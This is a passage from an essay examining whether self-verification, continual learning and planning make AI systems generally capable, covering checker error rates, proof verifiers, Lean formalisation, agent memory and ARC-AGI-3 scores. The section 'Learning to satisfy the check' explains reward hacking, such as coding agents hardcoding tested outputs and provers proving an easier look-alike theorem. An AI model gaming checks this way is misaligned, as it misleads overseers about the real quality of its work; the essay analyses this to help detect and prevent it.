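Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 30 right (p = 0.3). A checker that accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2) will accept 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted answers are right, up from 30% before the check, and the checker rejects only three right answers.

Now suppose the checker makes some of the same mistakes as the generator. Half of the 70 wrong answers come from these shared mistakes, so the checker accepts all 35 of them. As before, it accepts a fifth of the other 35, which adds seven. This raises f to 42 out of 70, or 0.6. Of the 69 accepted answers, 27 are correct, or about 39%, which is not much better than with no check.

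Repeating the check helps only if the checks fail independently. Two independent checks with f = 0.2 would together accept 4% of wrong answers, and accuracy would rise from 66% to about 90%. But repeating the check any number of times would not remove the 35 errors that come from a shared blind spot. Even if repetition removed every other error and kept all 27 right answers, accuracy would reach only 44%.

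The same check is also less trustworthy on harder problems. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, if a model gets 5% of its answers right, 19% of the accepted answers are right. To get 99% accuracy from the model that gets 30% right, a business would need a checker that accepts only about one in 250 wrong answers.

### The self-correction studies of 2023 and 2024

Language models in 2023 were poor at checking their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. Some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

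Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) compared self-criticism with criticism from a correct checking program. One of their tasks was graph colouring, where the solver colours a network of points so that no two linked points match. Colourings are easy to check, yet GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own than when it answered once. It did much better with the checking program. Telling the model only that it was wrong worked nearly as well as explaining its mistakes, so most of the benefit came from having several attempts and a reliable way to pick the good one.

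In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy improved when it generated many answers, scored them itself and kept the ones it scored highest. They called this improvement the generation-verification gap. It tended to be larger for models trained with more computation. They found almost no gap on factual questions, which makes sense if the model has to check its answers from memory. Only the largest models had a substantial gap on Sudoku, so a problem that a program can easily check is evidently not always easy for a language model to check.

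### Training a model to find its own faults

These models had received little or no training in checking their own work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to provide that training. Developers commonly train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often call a flawed proof valid even when the flaw is obvious, which means their f is high.

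The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an existing model, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They then trained a language model to verify proofs by writing a critique and giving a grade. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematician's grade and s′ was the verifier's.

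Under this reward, the verifier could get full marks for correctly giving a bad proof a low grade, even if the faults it cited did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the grade. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. These quality scores came from the meta-verifier itself, so a separate expert rating would have been stronger evidence.

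The next step was to train the model that writes the proofs. When it had to write and assess a proof together, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model accurately identifies its flaws, and nothing if the model rates it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1, so the model gets some reward for reporting a flaw and much more for fixing it.

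For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times, writing a critique each time. It used the critiques to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90.

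The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks. When a proof fell short, the model could usually identify its real faults. This ability to judge its own work matters more than the medals do to the claim that planning and self-verification are enough. The experts' grades suggest that the 64 checks, though all made by one model, seldom all missed the same error. Still, the competitions supplied only 24 problems, all with known solutions, and DeepSeek ran the evaluation itself. The method also needed mathematicians who could grade proofs to a common standard, at least at first, though automatic grades replaced theirs in the last two rounds of training.

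### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Solutions to research problems are harder to check because nobody has a reference solution. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten such problems in February 2026, it warned in *Our First Proof submissions* that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, its models could do more of that checking. For the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then translated each argument into the formal proof language Lean.

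In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

The largest test came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation behind an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Lean's kernel has checked every step of these proofs, and the remaining doubts are about what they establish.

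The other 58% have no such guarantee, and OpenAI cautioned that some might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Formalising the argument in Lean before publication would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

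Reports differ on who found the mistake. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI's pre-publication checks missed it, and someone caught it within a day.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because specialists had read few of the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about those without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*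 (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

The number of problems the model attempted also matters. OpenAI gave it about 4,000, so the published results cover roughly one in eleven. If a model correctly solved 9% of its problems, and its checker accepted 90% of the right proofs and 2% of the wrong ones, almost a fifth of the accepted proofs would be wrong, because failed attempts far outnumber successful ones. The 2% is invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can replace it with a measured figure. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders make a better estimate.

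Asking another model is not a reliable way to check a result. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results. Its output described the result as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result unless we know how often the model rejects correct research proofs.

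### What a Lean proof establishes

A Lean proof that passes the kernel shows that a formal statement follows from a set of axioms. Known ways to cheat include adding a convenient axiom and using Lean's keyword "sorry", which leaves a gap in the proof, but software can search for both. It is harder to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one. In *Updates*, the pseudonymous programmer gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and checking each proof against them, so that an AI can't pass by proving something else.

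People still have to read those statements, which is far less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the August release listed twelve main formal results, so a reader could compare twelve statements with the paper instead of working through 249 pages.

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof it was based on is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0 the false version gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. Astra found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. This proved the theorem, but someone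 using the Lean code to check the original argument would see that it had passed and wrongly conclude that the argument was sound.

They found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work too. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using derivatives four orders higher, while the closest Lean version needs derivatives five orders higher, which makes it a weaker result. The pressure estimate and its proof also differ. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but the Lean code doesn't verify the proof in the paper, which mathematicians are reading to learn the method.

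Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. So no program can translate every such text faithfully, but a mathematician can still compare a single statement with its translation.

A later announcement raised a more serious doubt about what a formal statement means. In October, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, and that this was part of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists at first held back the 1,147-page proof, then released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the problem excludes this kind unless the solver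 also proves further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the project, but he quotes the exclusion, which anyone can check. If he is right, the claim about the prize problem was false even though Lean's kernel checked the proof correctly.

In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the committee's assessments of this material mostly check whether the formal statements match the written claims. Those checks are useful because the kernel can't do them. The kernel can't judge novelty either. Scientific American reported that, after the August release, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

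### Learning to satisfy the check

The value of f, which the examples so far treat as fixed, can rise when a developer trains a model by rewarding whatever the checker accepts. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers, 5% of crude errors and 95% of convincing errors. The figures below are invented to show how this happens.

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
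| Right | 30 | 30 |
| Crude errors | 60 | 10 |
| Convincing errors | 10 | 60 |
| Accepted by the checker | 39.5 | 84.5 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 68% | 32% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted (f) | 18% | 82% |

The model hasn't become any better at the task, but its acceptance rate has more than doubled. A developer who watches only that rate will conclude that the model has improved greatly. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training makes rewarded outputs more common, and a convincing error earns the reward as often as a right answer and is often easier to produce. For instance, a coding agent rewarded when the tests pass may learn to write a program that returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs and fails on all others.

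DeepSeek's verifier had a loophole of this kind, because it could receive full marks for a critique listing faults that didn't exist. The meta-verifier largely closed it. The researchers also kept retraining the verifier as the proof generator improved. They ran many critiques of each new proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults, and added the results to the training data. Shao and colleagues report that these automatic grades agreed well with experts' grades in quality checks. Such comparisons are essential, because a verifier and a generator that train each other could otherwise both come to favour proofs that only look right.

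Lean's kernel is much harder to cheat, because it accepts almost no invalid steps. A system under pressure to pass it is more likely to succeed by proving something else, perhaps an easier theorem with a similar name. A developer can prevent this by fixing the statement in advance, as gasstationmanager suggests, if someone can write the correct statement.

### Which work self-verification can carry

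Self-verification works best when a wrong result breaks a rule that someone can write down. Formal mathematics is the clearest case, and more of mathematics is being formalized. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, the American start-up AxiomMath has used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company expects this to make new results in the field easier to verify. Many office tasks also have simple rules that an agent can check. It can compare the dates on a booking form with the itinerary before it pays, or confirm that the invoices add up to the total. These checks almost always catch the errors they target, as long as the agent runs them and acts on the result.

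Where no exact rule exists, trained verifiers can still do well if experts agree on what a good answer looks like and have graded enough examples. DeepSeek's contest proofs are one example. Checking a text against its sources, as Fable 5.2 did for Ethan Mollick's poetry course, is similar. The developer still has to measure f on a sample that people have graded, and measure it again after further training. Simply adding another reviewing agent may achieve little. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that adding to the harness did not consistently improve reliability.

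A model's approval of its own work is weak evidence of its quality when the work is a research direction, a business strategy or a matter of taste. The model uses much the same judgement to produce the work and to check it, so it is likely to miss the same flaws both times. Training a better verifier is also difficult because experts disagree about the grades, or nobody knows the right grade until years later. The model can still check the parts that have rules, such as the budget in a business plan, and leave the rest to a person or the market.

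The sufficiency claim's third premise, that developers can add the missing abilities, is therefore well supported for self-verification in mathematics. DeepSeek's training made its model better at judging proofs, but nothing in the results suggests that the model also got better at judging business plans. If each field needs its own rules or graded examples, developers will have to add self-verification one field at a time, and in some fields they don't yet know how.

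## Learning after training

A new employee learns much of her job by doing it, noticing what goes wrong and remembering it next time, so nobody has to write the whole job down in advance. If AI systems were capable of the same continual learning, developers wouldn't have to supply rules or graded examples for every field.

Continual learning is different from the ability to read a lot at once. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, distinguishes the amount of text a model can attend to from whether information is still available in a later session. A model might read a thousand pages in one session and retain nothing from them in the next. For information to last, it has to stay in the context, be saved in an external store such as a file, or change the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

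### Context, notes and weights

When a user rewrites a clumsy paragraph and asks the model to continue, the new version stays in the context and the next paragraph is usually better, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Its great advantage is speed, because one correction may be enough.

The lesson lasts only as long as the text stays in the context, so it disappears when the session ends, or sooner if the harness compacts the session by replacing a long history with a summary. Long contexts also require much more computation. A standard language model compares each word with all the text before it, so ten times as much text means about a hundred times as many comparisons. Even text that stays in the context can lose its influence. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* describes this problem, which researchers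 at Meta call "behavioral state decay". For example, an agent recognises a constraint early on but later violates it while fixing an unrelated bug.

A coding agent's notes remain after a session ends. According to *Memorix* (2026), they include instruction files, which the harness loads before work starts, and material from earlier sessions, such as patches and intermediate results. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) trains agents to depend on notes. When the context is nearly full, the agent must write a file describing the state of the task. The harness then clears the context and gives the agent only the file's location, so the agent loses anything it did not write down.

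Notes are easy to store, and a person can read, correct or delete them. But the agent has to load the right ones at the right moment, and a wrong note can cause errors for a long time. Thomas gives an example from Anthropic in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. While playing Pokémon Red, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building and kept going back over the same route. After Anthropic's team had the notes checked against the session log, Claude found its way to the next city.

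A lesson stored in the weights takes up no context, and the model doesn't have to look it up. Storing lessons this way suits skills that are hard to put into words. However, training usually needs many examples and can damage skills the model already has, and nobody can delete a single mistaken lesson from the weights.

### Why new training can erase old skills

Suppose a tiny model predicts the length of a meeting by adding one weight if it is a team meeting and another if it falls on a Monday. Monday team meetings last 60 minutes, and after training on those, both weights are 30. The model then trains only on team meetings from other days, which last 20 minutes. This lowers the team-meeting weight to 20 and leaves the Monday weight at 30, because none of the new examples fall on a Monday. The model now predicts 50 minutes for a Monday team meeting, although those meetings still last 60.

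Weights of 20 and 40 would fit both kinds of meeting, but nothing in the new examples pushes the Monday weight to 40. Language models have billions of weights, many of which contribute to several skills, so training on one task can disturb other skills. Researchers call severe loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the meeting model, including some Monday examples would lead to the right pair of weights.

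*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows both forgetting and a remedy for it in small programs that learned four parking tasks one after another. Two of the three learning methods showed forgetting after a switch to a new task. The third kept its earlier skills as long as its store of past examples still contained enough from the earlier tasks. These programs are much simpler than language models, so the results can't be used to estimate how much a large model would forget. But the third method's dependence on past examples shows why replay is harder for a business that adapts somebody else's model, since the business usually doesn't have the original training data.

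Another remedy is to leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, for each task. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) used adapters to store an agent's reflections on its own mistakes. The agent's success rate was 10.3 percentage points higher than when it had the same reflections in its context. But the agent did worse with an adapter meant for a different task than with no adapter, so the system needed another component to choose the right one. Adapters protect old skills, but finding the right lesson at the right time is still a problem, as it is with notes.

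An agent can get worse at old tasks even if its weights don't change. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gave agents more and more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents, and retested them on earlier tasks. The largest drop in the score for retained performance was 34.7%, in a test that added helper agents.

### The case that learning is the main obstacle

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent over a hundred hours trying to build language model tools to help him produce it. He rated the models five out of ten at tidying transcripts, picking clips and helping write essays. He complained that he could adjust their instructions, but they didn't improve the way his human editors had.

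Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model that can't do this may be a poor employee even if it starts out better than the average person. He compares working with such a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

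Leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton had made a related argument that spring in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They thought learning from human-written data was approaching its limits, because such data can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. They expected future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, gathered continuously over months or years, with rewards based on the results of their actions rather than on a person's opinion of those actions in advance. For example, a health assistant might track someone's sleep and heart rate for months and learn which advice helped.

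Their evidence included AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another 100 million by interacting with a proof checker. That success is harder to repeat where experience is slow and expensive. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that today's training needs both a checkable result and a task that a thousand copies of a model can attempt over and over from the same starting point. Proofs and software can be attempted this way, but election campaigns and court cases can't. To learn from a single campaign, a model would have to learn much more from each experience.

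Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that this is a difference of degree. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He wrote that models are worse than people at judging their own results in a way that holds up under training, and that they learn less from each attempt, but that both were improving. If he is right, learning depends partly on self-verification, because a model that can't tell a good business plan from a bad one can't learn much from practising on its own.

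Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the usual bottleneck. In 2025, agents often failed at software tasks that took a person three hours, far less than the months a human newcomer has to improve. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, so the comparison with a person who has had months to learn is more relevant than when Patel wrote.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that he would say the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research first. In December 2025, Patel wrote that companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

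### Could notes and long contexts be enough?

The obvious reply to Patel is that an assistant doesn't need new weights if it can read all its past experience in its context. He raises this reply himself in his later essay, asking why we can't put the six months of experience an employee needs to become productive into the context.

Suppose a small accountancy firm takes on an AI assistant. The written rules say any partner can approve a payment, but in practice everyone asks Maria about the large ones. One client expects a phone call before any letter. The firm also writes to the tax office in a way that nobody could describe, though everyone notices when a letter is wrong.

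If the firm produces 10,000 words a day, six months of work comes to about 1.25 million words, or roughly 1.7 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. This is a large but not unreasonable amount. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could almost always find a fact planted among a million tokens, as Voss (2026) notes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. But in that test, the prompt specified what to look for. Nobody will ask the assistant whether there is a custom about large payments. It has to connect a few emails from different months with the invoice it is handling, and if people settle these things by talking to Maria in person, there may be no emails to find.

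A note works well for Maria's rule. Once one partner corrects the assistant, it writes a line in a file and needn't make that mistake again. Retraining would be a poor choice here, because large payments are rare and the rule will change when Maria retires. Training suits the letters better, because a page of advice about tone may not help much and the firm has years of old letters to train on. Greenblatt likewise said that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's problem with his podcast.

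So a mixture of methods could cover all three habits, if somebody sets it up and points out what the assistant has missed. Real requests will often need several kinds of memory together. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for long-term assistants, 303 of the 360 tasks that involve taking action require the agent to remember both facts about the user and how to carry out a procedure. Writing to the client who expects a phone call also needs both. It is harder to say what the assistant will learn if nobody corrects it.

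### What agents keep when nobody tells them

*Continual-ARC* (2026) measures this with small grid puzzles that return later with new inputs, so the agent can reuse the rule it worked out but not its old answer. The agent loses one point for each wrong answer and each demonstration, and all 16 if it fails to solve the puzzle. An agent that remembers the rule should therefore lose fewer points when the puzzle returns.

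*Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026) found that the notes agents chose to keep barely reduced the cost in three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna. One harness loaded its saved skills on almost every return visit, but they contained general advice that didn't affect the cost. Another never created the store meant to carry its lessons between sessions. When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle, the agents achieved between 17% and 62% of the savings possible through learning.

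These agents could store a useful lesson and use it later, but they lacked the judgement to see which lessons were worth storing. In the accountancy firm, they might write "always check approvals carefully" and leave out Maria. When the agent retrieved a note about the specific puzzle, it solved 52% of the puzzles, compared with 81% when it had no such note. The notes may not have caused the failures, because the agent may have written them mostly about the hardest puzzles.

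Other experiments show notes causing harm. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) tests Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the agent revises its own notes as it works. On simulated household chores, it came close to the best result. On a simulated shopping site, it scored 0.136, while the same model without notes scored 0.429. The study's own method accepts a change to the notes only if it improves performance on tasks set aside for testing. No change passed on the shopping site, so the agent worked much as it would have without notes. A firm would need a similar check before letting an assistant rewrite its own instructions, but few offices have a set of past tasks with known right answers.

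Practice also seems to help more with speed than with quality. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept their files and experience from one research task to the next with agents that started each task from scratch. Experience helped most when time or computing power was limited. With larger budgets, the inexperienced agents partly caught up by working longer on each task. The experienced agents sometimes applied an old lesson where it didn't fit, and so searched too narrowly.

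### Many tasks without a reset

Most benchmarks give an agent a clean start for each task, which isn't possible in an office. In *No Reset* (2026), Romain Froger and colleagues arranged tasks from GAIA2, a test of general assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, into sequences. The conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carried over from each task to the next. Voss reports that agents which did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences. In *HandsOffBench*, Chua (2026) similarly found that agents did substantially worse on subtasks of everyday projects when they worked on the whole project than when they did the same subtasks in isolation.

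By contrast, a good employee's tenth task in a new job usually goes better than her first. The agents' decline has several possible causes. The relevant facts get harder to find as the history grows, files from an earlier job may be wrong, and a model tends to make more errors when it can see its own earlier ones. Agents may also get less careful. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that in long data analyses, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in the job than at the beginning, as they relied more on what they had already built.

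Clearing everything throws away good work along with bad, so it isn't a general solution. *LongDS-Bench* reset the agents' working environment once partway through, which helped in tasks where they had been getting most answers wrong and hurt in tasks where they had been getting most right. Some of this may be chance, since a run selected for going badly will tend to look better on a second attempt. But it makes sense that a reset would help only if what the agent has accumulated does more harm than good.

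Froger and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for one task at a time, so it doesn't penalize the agent for leaving things in a state that hurts later tasks. Their method, sequential reinforcement learning, trains on whole sequences of tasks, in which a messy file or a wrong note from one task can spoil a later one. According to Voss, this made agents more reliable, including on kinds of task they hadn't trained on. Voss gives no figures for the loss or the improvement, and the paper was still under review in December 2026, so it is hard to say how much of the problem the training solves.

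A robotics experiment gives some idea of what such training can do. *CRONOS* (2026) had robot-control models perform four tasks in a row. Models trained with the usual frequent resets and models trained with fewer did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training with fewer resets and 26% after training with frequent ones. The gap was wider by the fourth task. A robot arm faces different problems from an office assistant, such as an object left in an awkward place, but both have to work with whatever the last task left behind.

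Training on sequences can teach an agent to keep tidy files and reread its notes, which should make it better at learning from an office. But this training happens before the agent starts its job, so it can't teach the agent anything about Maria.

### Partly added

An AI system can keep learning without changing its weights. If an assistant makes a mistake, records the correction and gets the same thing right a year later, it has learned something, as a person with a good notebook has. Calling this mere imitation would be too harsh. By this standard, developers have already given AI systems some ability to learn, including the agents in *Continual-ARC* that saved programs when instructed to.

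Patel's editors were valuable because they noticed small things without being told, worked out which ones mattered, and turned them into skill. Current systems still mostly lack this ability. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning so far as "entirely explicit", meaning text files and the harnesses that load them. Adapters show that an agent can also store lessons in weights, but no assistant yet does this every night with everything it saw that day without losing older skills.

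The sufficiency claim therefore correctly counts learning among the missing abilities, and the case for including learning is stronger than the case for including planning. Its premise that developers can supply the missing abilities is only partly supported for learning. Developers have built ways to store experience, but agents are still poor at deciding what to store. That decision depends on the same judgement that agents lack when they check their own work in fields without clear rules.

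## Learning, planning and checking in one system

Combining planning, checking and learning in one system may reduce the weaknesses each has alone. A system that can tell good results from bad ones can choose which experiences to learn from, and what it learns improves its next plan. A game-playing program combined all three as early as 2017, so games are a good place to look for this effect.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

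AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it was given only the rules and began with random moves. Its neural network takes a position and returns two estimates. One is p, a probability for each legal move, which should be higher for better moves. The other is v, the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

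AlphaZero plans each move with a tree search. It follows a line of moves from the current position, favoring moves that look good but also trying some it has explored less. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the program uses this to update its estimate for every move along the line. After hundreds of lines, it calculates the share that began with each possible first move. These shares, π, are usually a better guide than the network's initial move probabilities, p, because they take later moves into account.

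At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

for the positions in the game, plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win, and the second as its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices. Suppose the network gave a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search looked further ahead and chose it 60% of the time. After training, the network will rate such sacrifices higher, so the next search can spend more of its time on them. The better search then provides better training data.

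The exact win condition keeps this cycle aimed at winning. The rules never count a lost game as a win, so AlphaZero couldn't learn to pass this check any other way.

Within 24 hours, AlphaZero was superhuman at all three games and had beaten a champion program in each. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero needed about 20 million practice games to reach superhuman chess and 44 million to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time.

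The same method worked for three games, but it produced a separate player for each. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's search also used the rules to determine what position each move would lead to. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned a substitute for the rules from experience. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, explains that MuZero learns to predict only the rewards, values and moves that planning requires, without reconstructing everything it observes. Its developers therefore had to provide less help, but they still had to train it separately for each game.

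So learning, planning and an exact check don't give generality by themselves. The sufficiency claim could still be true, because it is about adding these three abilities to a language model that already has broad knowledge. But the claim depends heavily on the model having that knowledge.

Defenders can reply that a language model supplies the breadth AlphaZero lacked, since its training covers chess, tax law and plumbing and it needn't start any of them from random moves. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts a limited version of this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced its benchmark of the same name. It says that reasoning models can automate any domain that their training has covered well and in which something gives them exact feedback on whether they are right. But it considers the need for training coverage a defect, because human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a domain.

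That contrast is overstated, because few people reason well about contract law without having studied it. Still, a person can learn an unfamiliar board game in an evening, without 20 million practice games. A good test of the reply would therefore use tasks that no text describes and allow only a little experience of each.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is such a test, made up of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The model gets instructions to win the game, but no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning.

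Suppose a level shows a blue square, a grey wall with a gap and a yellow outline. The player presses a key and the square moves left. It passes through the gap and touches a red cell, and the outline changes shape. Perhaps the square has to fit the outline, and the red cell switches which of the two must change. The player has to think of that possibility, test it and then plan a route. The next level might add a second square that copies every move.

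The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic notions that people share, such as that objects persist and can block one another. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. There are 25 public games for demonstration. Two harder sets of 55 games each are private, and official scores for commercial models come from one of these, the semi-private set.

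Scores depend on the number of actions the player takes as well as the number of levels it completes. If people typically need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent gets

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking is free, as only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight: level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

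To set h, the foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for the first time, and h is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed the level. The common claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

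### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.4% or less. Scores rose quickly over the rest of the year, but they depended heavily on the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
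| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation announced in December. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

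The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves it keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing context. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form the testers can't read, and summarize long histories.

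Suppose a model spends a page working out that a door opens only when two blocks line up, and rules out four other explanations along the way. If it notes only "moved left, door opened", then under the Standard harness it has to work out the rule again on the next move, and may get it wrong. With the adapter, it can still see the full page of reasoning.

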